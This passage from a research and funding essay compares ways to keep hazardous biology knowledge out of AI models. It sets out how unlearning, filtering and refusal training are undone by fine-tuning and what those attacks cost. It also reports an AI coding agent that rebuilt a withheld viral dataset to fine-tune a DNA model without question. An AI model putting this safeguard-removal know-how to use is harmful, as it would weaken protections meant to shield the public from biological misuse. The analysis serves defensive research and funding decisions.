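The weights never change and the set of known attacks only grows, so this number can never rise. The history of RMU shows how fast it can fall. If a developer had published an RMU-treated model in March 2024 based on its WMDP scores, they could have done nothing about the copies already downloaded when three separate groups reported ways to reverse RMU before the end of that year.

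The protection needs to last until the model stops being worth attacking. An attacker gains nothing by breaking the safeguard once someone publishes an equally capable model without it. For a general chatbot, such a model may take a year or so to appear. Specialised tools can stay useful much longer. ProteinMPNN, for example, came out in 2022, and researchers were still using it as a standard for protein design in 2026.

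Robust unlearning would be worth most in open models, by the same arithmetic as before. In the closed model, refusals and classifiers let through 2 of every 100 hazardous requests, and a robust method that failed 10% of the time would stop 1.8 of them. A person running an open model can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals, so all 100 requests reach whatever knowledge the model has, and the same method would stop 90. Shallow unlearning would stop almost none, because whoever removes the refusals is already fine-tuning the model and can remove the unlearning in the same run.

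Current unlearning methods therefore offer the least protection for open-weight models, where a good method would help most. Accidental relearning is also more likely to go unnoticed in these models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that organisations routinely fine-tune models on their internal data, and when the weights are open, the developer doesn't get to retest the fine-tuned model before it is used.

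### A general model and a registered one

Kyle O'Brien proposes pretraining a model on filtered data and then making two versions of it, so that developers don't have to choose one level of knowledge for everyone. The general version would get the usual post-training and serve more than 99% of users. It might know as much biology as a first-year doctoral student. The other version would be pretrained further on the documents the filter removed, and only people who register in advance, such as biologists, could use it. O'Brien argues that few scientists need the dangerous material and that most of the risk of misuse comes from the general public.

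A developer could also make the same pair of models by unlearning. It would train one model on everything, keep that model for registered users, and unlearn the subject from a copy for everyone else. The registered model would be as good as the developer can make it, but the general model might still contain the knowledge. Filtering keeps the knowledge out of the general model, but the registered model then learns the subject late and may not catch up. O'Brien notes that filtered models can learn the missing subject if they get enough data.

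The general model relearns much more easily after unlearning than after filtering. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the model treated with RMU needed fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of biology text to reach the level of a normal model, while the filtered models needed 85 million with a narrow filter and 92 million with a broad one. If the company plans to publish the general model's weights, that gap favours filtering. If both models will stay on its servers and users can only prompt them, nobody can exploit the gap through fine-tuning, and unlearning costs far less and can also deal with hazards discovered after pretraining.

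If a company wants more than two versions, training a separate filtered model for every combination of subjects is infeasible at the scale of leading systems. O'Brien's branching avoids repeating most of the pretraining. Roland and colleagues tested branches made by training small sets of added weights at 800 million parameters, and these branches kept and lost the right subjects about as well as separately filtered models did. But small sets of weights may be too small to hold everything a model would learn about a subject in pretraining, and running full-size branches is wasteful if only a few people use each one. GRAM, which puts each subject in a removable module, needed a fifth of the training that filtering would have taken for five versions. It also removed hazardous knowledge far better than filtering or branching when only part of the hazardous text was labeled.

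Two other designs keep the general and restricted versions inside one model. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) starts from a type of network that contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and uses only some of them at a time. It adds private experts that the server switches on for authorised requests. The prompt can't change the authorisation, and the server treats a missing or malformed authorisation as a denial. The design assumes that attackers can write any prompt but can't touch the weights or the server, so it suits closed models but doesn't protect against theft of the weights.

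*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) trains one set of weights with two configurations, one public and one that requires a key. When the model learned Spanish in the keyed configuration, the public one showed no improvement. This would let a developer publish a model and give the key to trusted users. But every published copy would contain the restricted knowledge, protected only by the key, and if the key leaked, the developer couldn't revoke it for copies already downloaded. The design is also uncomfortably similar to Roger's hypothetical password-protected model, whose hidden knowledge outsiders couldn't detect.

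### Where the risk lies

Nobody has measured how much of the danger from leading models comes from each mode of release. The strongest models are closed, and O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 that open models trail them by six to twelve months. A new hazardous ability therefore appears first in closed models, where attackers can reach it only through prompting, misuse by approved users or theft, and appears in open models later.

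A rough calculation suggests that the later period matters more for any particular ability. Say that it exists only in closed models for nine months and that their safeguards let through 2% of attempts, while open models let through all of them. With equal numbers of attempts per month, those nine months produce as many successes as

$$9 \times 0.02 = 0.18$$

months of open availability, which is between five and six days. On these assumptions, nearly all the successful misuse of that ability would happen through open weights, and a funder should care far more about robust unlearning than about another layer for closed models.

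Several things could change the answer. Defenders use the nine months to patch software and improve screening, so an attack that succeeds early may do more harm than many later ones. Closed models have also improved by the time open ones catch up, and if harm rises steeply with ability, the few people who get past the newest model's safeguards could do more harm than the many who download a weaker open model. Theft is the hardest to assess because it may never happen to a leading model, but the groups most able to steal one, such as foreign intelligence services, are also among the most able to use it.

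Robust unlearning would reduce the risk from open weights only if the developers of the best open models used it. If one developer removed all hazardous biology knowledge from its model but a rival published an equally strong model that still had that knowledge, an attacker would download the rival's.

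## Attacker recovery cost as a test for funding

A safeguard's value therefore depends on both whether anyone can break it and what other options the attacker has. A funder who insisted on an unbreakable safeguard would probably fund nothing. A more useful test is how much a safeguard adds to the cost of the attacker's cheapest route.

### Measuring the added cost

Recovery cost is what an attacker spends to bring the knowledge back to a useful level. For a particular attack $a$, it has five parts:

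$$R_a = c_a + d_a + k_a + w\,t_a + p_a F.$$

Here $c_a$ is the price of computing, $d_a$ the price of suitable data, and $k_a$ the price of skill, such as an engineer's wages. The attack takes $t_a$ days, and each day costs the attacker $w$. In the last term, $p_a$ is the chance of getting caught and $F$ is what the attacker would then lose. The attacker needs only one working attack, so the recovery cost $R$ is the smallest $R_a$ among the attacks available to them.

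The attacker may also be able to get the same help without touching the protected model, by using another open model, searching the literature or hiring an expert. Call the cost of the cheapest alternative $A$. If $R_0$ is the recovery cost before the developer adds a safeguard and $R_1$ is the cost afterwards, the safeguard adds

$$V = \min(R_1, A) - \min(R_0, A).$$

Suppose an open-weight model contains hazardous biology knowledge but is trained to refuse questions about it, and an attacker can train away the refusals for $50. Unlearning might add $2 to that cost, because the fine-tuning run that removes the refusals also reverses the unlearning. Filtering the training data might raise the cost to $20,050. But if a rival developer has published an equally good unfiltered model that costs $500 to use, the attacker can use that one instead, so the filter adds only $450.

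Now suppose that every comparable open model is trained on filtered data and the attacker's next cheapest option is to hire an expert for $30,000. The same filter then adds $20,000 to the attacker's cost. Persuading the last major open-weight developer to filter its data could therefore be worth more than making everyone else's filters twice as strong.

An attacker also always has the option of training an equivalent model without the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,632 hours of H100 time to train one of their models. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour in late November. At that price the training run would cost about $46,000, so even a perfect safeguard on that model could hardly add more than that to an attacker's costs. This limit is much higher for leading systems.

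### What the published attacks cost

Maiwald and colleagues' method for converting computing into money also works for other attacks. They assume an H100 runs at 34% of its theoretical top speed, or about 1.2 billion billion operations an hour. On that assumption, restoring their largest filtered protein model took 12 to 20 hours, which cost $47 to $79 at their price of $4 an hour and would cost $35 to $59 at EconoTimes' price.

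O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks on their filtered text models took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. According to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*, Amazon Web Services now charges $39.80 an hour in most regions for a server with eight H200s (AWS, *Amazon EC2 P5e instances are generally available via EC2 Capacity Blocks*, 2024). That is $4.98 per chip-hour, so 34 chip-hours cost $169. At EconoTimes' figure of $6.88 per chip-hour, the total is $234.

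Studies of unlearning rarely give a price, but the size of their attacks allows an estimate. O'Brien and colleagues list the largest attacks that earlier researchers tried. By their figures, Che and colleagues processed at most 1,024 texts in one attack, and Deeb and Roger at most 6,280, counting repeats. Assume a model with 8 billion weights, 2,000 tokens per text, and the usual six operations per weight per token:

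$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (6280 \times 2000) \approx 6\times10^{17}.$$

The larger attack would take about half an hour on an H100, and the smaller one about five minutes. These estimates are probably too high, because many of the texts were much shorter than 2,000 tokens. They leave out software setup and failed attempts, but twenty attempts at the larger attack would still cost only about $30. The same method gives an upper estimate for Qi and colleagues, who defeated TAR and often trained for longer than necessary.

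| Safeguard | Chip time | Rental cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, text model with 8 billion weights (estimate) | 5 to 30 minutes, H100 | $0.25 to $1.50 | Most of the knowledge returned |
| TAR, text model with 8 billion weights (estimate) | Up to 5 hours, H100 | Up to $15 | The safeguard failed |
| Filtering, protein model with 3 billion weights | 12 to 20 hours, H100 | $35 to $59 | Performance fully returned |
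| Filtering, text model with 6.9 billion weights | 34 hours, H200 | $169 to $234 | The safeguard held |

The last row differs from the others because the attack failed. It gives a budget at which filtering held, and breaking the filter could cost $300 or $300,000. Maiwald and colleagues estimated under $100 because they took the 17 hours to cover all four of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. On that reading, one run would take about 10 chip-hours and cost $50. The arithmetic supports their reading, since one run of that size should take an H100 between ten and eleven hours. But the filtering was still holding when the runs ended, so the experiment doesn't show that $50 or $100 would undo it.

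Either way, the sum is small for a serious attacker. Someone with $25,000 could afford an attack a hundred times as large as the one that failed. Renting two chips for a day also looks like ordinary work, so a cloud company would have little reason to notice.

### Data and skill

Compute is often the smallest part of the recovery cost. Li and colleagues reported spending over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues, who used the biology papers from that project to attack their filtered models, suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. If the data cost $30,000, the compute in the last row of the table would be less than 1% of the total.

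In a comparison of filtering and unlearning, the data an attacker needs also matters more than the compute. An attacker can undo unlearning by training the model on harmless text, but has to supply the missing knowledge to undo filtering. Filtering loses most of this advantage where that knowledge is public and ready to use, as viral protein sequences are.

Data can cost far more than compute. In an extreme example, GovAI estimates that training AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, cost around $1 million in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public database of protein structures it was trained on took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion.

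However, attackers only need to assemble a hazardous dataset once, because whoever does so can share it. Everyone who gets a copy then needs only compute and skill.

Attackers also need less expertise than they used to. In March 2026, GovAI author Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, tried to repeat Black and colleagues' fine-tuning of the DNA model Evo 2 with the help of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, while the expert behind the original study had needed several weeks. Black and colleagues had withheld their dataset, so the agent built a similar one from public sources. It never refused or asked what the work was for.

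The agent still needed supervision. After a restart, it forgot a correction it had made to the data, and Lukosiute didn't notice. The fine-tuned model became much better at predicting the viruses it had trained on, with perplexity falling from 3.61 to 2.44. On viruses it hadn't seen, perplexity fell from 3.60 to 3.09, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. The comparison with the expert isn't quite fair, because Lukosiute could use training code that other researchers had since published.

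So the experiment suggests that a person who understands AI no longer needs to understand biology to attempt the attack, though it doesn't show that a complete novice could do the same. GovAI expects agents to need less help in future. It considers the risk from this particular model low, because other public models already do better at relevant tasks. In terms of the formula, the alternative took fewer resources than the attack, so Evo 2's filter added almost nothing.

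### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI made a similar comparison before it released gpt-oss, with a much larger assumed budget. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, could collect specialised data and could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on chips, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Most relearning studies measure how much training it takes to restore some level of knowledge, whereas Wallace and colleagues asked how capable this attacker could make the model.

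OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants, to stop gpt-oss from refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model did as well as before on general tests. The researchers then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

They compared the results with what an attacker could already get from four other models. One was OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. For the biology tests, they removed o3's refusals to represent the most an attacker could hope to get by jailbreaking it. The other three, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, were open models.

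| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

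On four further tests by SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test both took, and neither could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker with a private copy of the software could perhaps make that many attempts, but on a live network the failures would probably attract attention.

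OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" capability level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. These findings contributed to the company's decision to release the weights.

The models are now outdated, but the design is still good. The developer gives the attacker every advantage it can, then measures how much the attacker gains over using the alternatives. Wallace and colleagues may still have underestimated what an attacker could do, because they didn't try further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. But they also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated the alternatives and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

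Judging each release against the others can also discourage safeguards. If ten developers publish equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk because the other nine are available, so none has a reason to pay for a safeguard. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels without any single one making a big difference, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. A funder can allow for this by calculating what a safeguard would add if all the leading open-weight developers adopted it, then discounting that figure by the chance that they won't.

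### Objections to using cost

The dollars and training steps an attacker needs to recover unlearned knowledge do not measure how much harm unlearning prevents. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far biosecurity test results fall short of estimating real danger. Maiwald and colleagues describe the same limit in their own results, since no existing benchmark translates better predictions of viral proteins into a level of biological risk.

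To get from cost to harm, one would need to know how many attackers give up at each price. Let $G(x)$ be the share of would-be attackers who would give up rather than pay $x$, counting each in proportion to the damage they might do. A safeguard then prevents a share

$$G(\min(R_1, A)) - G(\min(R_0, A))$$

of the harm. Nobody knows $G$, but it can't fall as the price rises. So if two safeguards protect the same knowledge in the same model and one costs every kind of attacker more to undo, that one prevents at least as much harm. The funder does need some estimate of harm to choose between protecting biology and protecting cybersecurity, and the cost measure doesn't help with that.

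Another objection is that average costs don't show how little the strongest attacker would need to spend. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, plotted the mean of four fine-tuning attacks, not the most successful one. Averaging over subjects can also mislead. In one of Maiwald and colleagues' mid-sized models, restoring knowledge of the hardest group of viruses took $14 to $15 of chip time at their prices, while two other groups took $2 or less.

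The remedy is to report the successful attack that needs the fewest resources for each subject. Even that may overstate the safeguard's strength, because once a skilled attacker has restored a model's knowledge and posted the new weights online, everyone else only has to download them. For an open-weight model, the most important attacker is therefore the most capable one who is willing to share.

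Costs also change over time. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the average H100 rental price at $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. The price hardly moved between July 2025 and March 2026, and demand has recently pushed up the price of the H200. But even if rental prices stay the same, newer chips and better software can do the same work for less, and AI agents make expertise cheaper.

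A reported recovery cost should therefore include a date, and a developer who relies on one should estimate how long it will last. The attacker's alternatives also get cheaper, so a safeguard can lose its value even if no one finds a better attack on it. Data is the most likely exception to these falling prices, because governments could make it more expensive by restricting new datasets.

The last objection is that a measured cost is only an upper bound on the true recovery cost. If somebody undoes a safeguard for $80, a cleverer attacker might do it for $5. Maiwald and colleagues tested only ordinary fine-tuning on the missing sequences and think that cheaper attacks may well exist. A failed attack is even less informative, because it shows only that this kind of attack needs a bigger budget.

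This makes the measure better at ruling out weak safeguards than at certifying strong ones. Once an attack has undone an unlearning method for $1.50, no later experiment can show that undoing it costs more. A high figure is credible only after several independent teams, preferably offered a cash prize for success, have tried and failed to lower it. Funding those attempts would be a good use of a small grant, since one attack on a model of this size costs so little.

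### Which attackers a given cost would stop

The table gives a rough idea of which attackers different costs would deter. The categories are judgments, because nobody has surveyed the budgets of would-be attackers. They apply only if no cheaper alternative exists and nobody has already shared a restored model.

| Cheapest route | Would probably stop | Would probably not stop |
|---|---|---|
| A few dollars, harmless text and an evening | People who only use a chat window | Anyone who can fine-tune a model or direct an agent to do it |
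| About $1,000, public data and a weekend | Curious or impulsive people | A determined person with a salary |
| Tens of thousands of dollars, scarce data and some expert help | Most people acting alone | Well-funded groups |
| Millions of dollars and a specialist team | Nearly everyone except governments and large organisations | States |

For open-weight models, the unlearning methods in the cost comparison belong in the first row. Making them ten times as expensive to undo would raise the attacker's cost from about $1.50 to $15, and they would still belong in that row. The same grant could achieve much more by funding work that forces attackers to find scarce data, because that could move a safeguard from the first or second row to the third.

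For a closed model, the risk of detection may deter attackers more than the price of chips. An attack that costs $2 on a downloaded copy could get a customer banned or investigated by the police if they tried it through a company's fine-tuning service. A person willing to spend $1,000 on an attack in private might not take that risk. Detection would be less of a deterrent to states and to criminals using stolen accounts.

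## Which results would reverse the ranking

For a funder worried mainly about deliberate misuse, the evidence so far supports ranking data filtering first for open-weight models and access restriction first for closed ones. New unlearning methods and safeguards added after pretraining rank below both. This ranking rests on a few years of experiments, mostly on small models. The table lists results that would justify reallocating money and researchers.

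| Agenda | Result | Where effort should move | Who could run the test, and rough cost | Answered by 2026 work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | In a model with at least 70 billion parameters, held-out facts from pretraining stay lost under varied attacks by independent teams, and restoring the knowledge costs nearly as much as teaching a model that never had it | From filtering to unlearning | Three university or non-profit teams, $200,000 to $800,000 | Partly, by Xiao and colleagues, on models of up to 9 billion parameters and with their own attacks |
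| Filtering | An attacker restores a large language model's missing knowledge for under $1,000, data included | From filtering to restrictions on models and data | EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, $50,000 to $250,000 | Yes for protein models, not yet for text models |
| Filtering | Filtering badly damages harmless science, or a filtered model with a search engine does as well as an unfiltered one | From filtering to access restriction and monitoring | A large developer, or a group with its own pretraining run, $1 million to $5 million or more | Barely |
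| Tamper resistance | A safeguard survives independent attacks costing a tenth as much as retraining, with little loss of general ability | From filtering to tamper resistance | University labs, $50,000 to $250,000 per safeguard | Mostly no for finished models, with a promising result for pretraining |
| Access restriction | Novices get as much help from an open-weight model as from the restricted one | From access restriction to filtering open models | A laboratory study with volunteers, probably over $1 million | Partly, since agents have rebuilt simple biological tools |
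| Access restriction | A hired team repeatedly gets past vetting, classifiers and bans | From access restriction to removing knowledge from closed models | Security specialists, $200,000 to $1 million | Partly, through companies' own tests |

The costs are rough estimates based on chip prices and the usual size of research grants. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists Challenge Fund awards of £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, offers up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026).

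### A result that would restore unlearning

The unlearning test has several conditions because a method can meet any one of them, such as slow recovery, without removing knowledge. After Rosati and colleagues altered its weights, the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model, which had been trained on the hazardous papers, needed 225 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the attacker's questions, compared with 150 for the filtered model, which had not been trained on them.

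Researchers should therefore combine the held-out test with a comparison of costs under the best attack on each model:

$$r = \frac{\text{cost of restoring the knowledge after unlearning}}{\text{cost of teaching it to a model that never had it}}.$$

If unlearning really removes the knowledge, $r$ should be close to 1. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment gives an $r$ of about 0.15 for RMU when compared with the narrowly filtered model. UNDO came close to 1 at its strongest setting, but only in very small models.

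The combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU has done best on the held-out test. Xiao and colleagues also tried it on Deeb and Roger's historical dates. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 25.9%, and the attack raised it to only 30.9%. MCU also reduced recovery on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

Before anyone pays for a test on a large model, a university lab could apply this combination to the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model and attack it alongside the filtered one. Both are public, so the lab could measure $r$ without new pretraining. A month of an engineer's time and a few thousand dollars of computing would probably be enough. If $r$ stayed near 0.15, the test on a large model could be postponed.

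### Results that would lower filtering

The model trained on filtered data in Deep Ignorance was still resisting relearning when O'Brien and colleagues stopped attacking it, so the obvious experiment is to continue until it relearns the filtered material. The experiment should also attack each model in whichever equivalent form is easiest to fine-tune. Rosati and colleagues have shown that this can change which model recovers first, but their runs were too short to settle the question.

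How the compute needed to restore a model grows with its size matters more than the amount needed for any one model. Maiwald and colleagues needed at most 0.44 × 10^18 operations to restore a protein model with 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 × 10^18 for 650 million, and 14 to 24 × 10^18 for 3 billion. Larger models learned faster per step, but filtering had also left them with more to recover. If compute kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost about $4,700 to $7,900 at their prices. A determined person could still afford that, so the protection from filtering large models would depend heavily on attackers having trouble finding the data.

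If the filter turned out to be easy to undo, the money should go to controls on data and models, not back to unlearning. Someone who can easily teach a filtered model the missing subject can probably teach it to a perfectly unlearned model too. Maiwald and colleagues' results give some support to data controls, because their models needed sequences from a virus family to predict that family well and did not readily generalise from other families.

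The other filtering test is harder for outsiders, because a small model can't do practical scientific work with or without a search engine. A large developer could pretrain two capable models, one on filtered data, and give both the same tools. Anthropic may already have useful evidence about the damage to harmless science from the filtering experiments that Jerry Wei described without figures. Publishing those figures would take very little effort.

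### Tamper resistance and access restriction

Attacks published in 2026 have made safeguards on finished models look worse. When Kuo and colleagues attacked such safeguards without fine-tuning, success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 97%. Their defence, ART, reversed only part of the increase.

Building in resistance during pretraining looks more promising. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on text with medical documents filtered out, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents.

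They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model trained with the method needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million for a model protected by filtering alone and 0.15 million for one with RMU applied after filtering. The method's advantage over filtering alone grew from 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest, while predictions of ordinary text barely worsened.

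But both attacks take very little compute. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, 2.09 million tokens would take an H100 about 40 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for filtering alone. On medical exam questions, the new method also lost its advantage over token filtering by the end of a longer attack. Glarou and Jaggi ran all the attacks themselves, so a grant for independent attacks on a larger version would be a good use of money. A 20-fold increase in the cost of an attack would matter a great deal if it started from thousands of dollars instead of a fraction of a cent.

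A useful test of access restriction compares what people can do with the restricted model and without it. In *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes a large laboratory study it is funding with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. The researchers will measure whether a leading AI model helps novices with biological tasks that normally take an expert. Adding a group that used the best open-weight model would show how much protection comes from restricting the leading one.

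### What a test is worth

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change how the funder spends the rest of the budget. The following example uses invented numbers.

A funder has $10 million to divide between unlearning and filtering, and believes there is a 20% chance that robust unlearning is achievable. If it is achievable, spending $u$ million on it produces $2\sqrt{u}$ units of benefit, and if not, the money is wasted. Spending $f$ million on filtering produces $\sqrt{f}$ units. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since four times the money buys only twice the benefit. When the chance of success is $p$, the best amount to spend on unlearning is

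$$u^* = 10 \times \frac{4p^2}{1+4p^2}.$$

At 20%, this comes to $1.4 million.

Now suppose that independent teams can attack the best current unlearning method before the funder decides. If robust unlearning is achievable, the method has a 60% chance of passing, because a good method may exist that nobody has found yet. If it isn't achievable, there is still a 10% chance of a pass, because the attackers may miss the attack that works. After a pass, the funder's probability becomes

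$$\frac{0.2\times0.6}{0.2\times0.6 + 0.8\times0.1} = 0.6.$$

| Result of the test | Chance that robust unlearning is achievable | Spend on unlearning | Spend on filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | $1.4 million | $8.6 million |
| Pass | 60% | $5.9 million | $4.1 million |
| Fail | 10% | $0.4 million | $9.6 million |

A pass would move $4.5 million into unlearning, but the chance of a pass is only 20%. The test raises the expected benefit from 3.41 units to 3.57, not counting its own cost. The funder would pay for the test from the same $10 million, so it is worth running only if it costs less than about $890,000. The large-model test in the first table costs less than that, though the top of its cost range is close to the limit.

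Weak attackers make the test far less valuable. If a method that doesn't work passes half the time instead of a tenth of the time, a pass raises the probability that a method works only from 20% to 23%, and the test is worth at most $30,000. When inventors attack their own method, the test is probably closer to this weaker version, so Xiao and colleagues' results should make a funder only slightly more confident.

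The test is also worth little to a funder who is already nearly certain. A funder who thinks the chance of robust unlearning is 1% should pay no more than about $10,000 for the stronger test, because even a pass would shift little money. A funder who has already promised the whole budget to filtering should pay nothing, unless the result could change a later budget.

### Why a low chance of success can still deserve money

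In the example, the funder still spends $400,000 on unlearning after a failed test, partly because the square root makes the first dollars spent on anything extremely valuable. A real project has a minimum size, and if the best allocation fell below it, the funder should spend nothing.

The reason behind the formula is sound, though. The first few filtering grants can go to the best teams and the most informative experiments. By the twentieth, the funder may be paying for slight variations on existing work, and an original unlearning project could be the better choice even if it is unlikely to succeed.

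The projects should also differ from one another. If ten projects each have a 5% chance of success and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If all ten are versions of one idea that either works or doesn't, the chance is still 5%. Ten new forget losses are close to this second case. A distillation project, an attempt to locate facts inside the network, and a method applied during pretraining would be less likely to fail for the same reason.

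Different agendas can also fail for the same reason. If AI agents can look up whatever a model doesn't know, as Wei expects them to do more and more, filtering and unlearning both lose value. Access restriction would still work, but it fails if someone steals the weights or an open model catches up. A funder who backs filtering and access restriction is therefore better protected against surprises than one who backs filtering and unlearning. A small amount of funding for unlearning would still help with hazards recognised only after pretraining, when it is too late to filter the data.

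Small grants suit this kind of uncertainty. A funder could give several teams $100,000 each, have other researchers attack the results, and keep funding whichever project survives. This costs far less than committing millions to one approach, and others could still learn from a failure if the teams published it.

The funder should cut funding for new suppression methods, which lower a model's WMDP score without any sign that the knowledge has left the weights, but not for evaluation. Independent attackers are useful whichever agenda does best, because they can also test whether a filter missed too much or a tamper-resistant model fails under an ordinary change of settings. Without them, the funder would have no good way to tell if the ranking was wrong.

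Basic research on how models store knowledge also deserves protection. Nobody knows why random birthdays added by fine-tuning were easier to remove than historical dates learned in pretraining, or exactly why filtering slows recovery. Work on unlearning can help another research agenda too. Glarou and Jaggi found a use for gradient ascent during pretraining, even though it ruins finished models.

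Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the technical safety research it wanted to fund, already made a similar distinction. To qualify as robust unlearning, a project had to test its method against attackers with full access to the weights, preferably using held-out facts. The suggested projects included testing methods that others had not yet evaluated this way, and trying to unlearn facts that a model had inferred without seeing them stated.

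### Where the money goes now

There is little public information about spending on the four agendas. Several funders have published calls for proposals, but these don't show how much each agenda receives, and companies' internal spending is even harder to determine.

Open Philanthropy listed robust unlearning as one of 21 research areas, but not among its favourites. It expected to spend about $40 million on the whole programme over five months, according to *A Call for AI Safety Research*. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) asked for both unlearning and tamper resistance by name in a call on biosecurity. The fund planned to give eight to ten biosecurity and cybersecurity projects $350,000 to $600,000 each, for a year at most.

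The fund later awarded more than $5 million to 11 organisations, chosen from over 100 proposals across these and other calls. None of the project titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions unlearning or tamper resistance. Most describe evaluations, monitoring or the detection of threats. A title can leave out part of a project, but these titles suggest that a call for unlearning research doesn't guarantee funding for it.

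The calls from 2026 put more weight on other work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, ran a biosecurity call that closed in May. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) listed possible projects, including better classifiers, tiered access, and an organisation that would regularly test whether a well-resourced group could get past companies' safeguards. The US State Department (2026) invited proposals for safeguards against the misuse of chemical and biological AI models.

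Other large programmes have different aims. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) excludes classifiers and similar safeguards but invites work on changing what models learn rather than just what they output, which could include some unlearning research. Britain's Alignment Project made £27 million available and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in February, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That money is for addressing risks from misaligned AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, so a project to keep hazardous knowledge from human attackers would fit poorly.

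Unlearning may therefore have less money to redirect than the dispute suggests. Pretraining data filtering may be more short of funding, since neither the AI Safety Fund's call nor Schmidt Sciences' agenda mentions it by name, and a serious filtering experiment costs far more than a typical unlearning project. A funder who accepts the current ranking would probably do more good by paying for one such experiment than by cancelling a few small unlearning grants.
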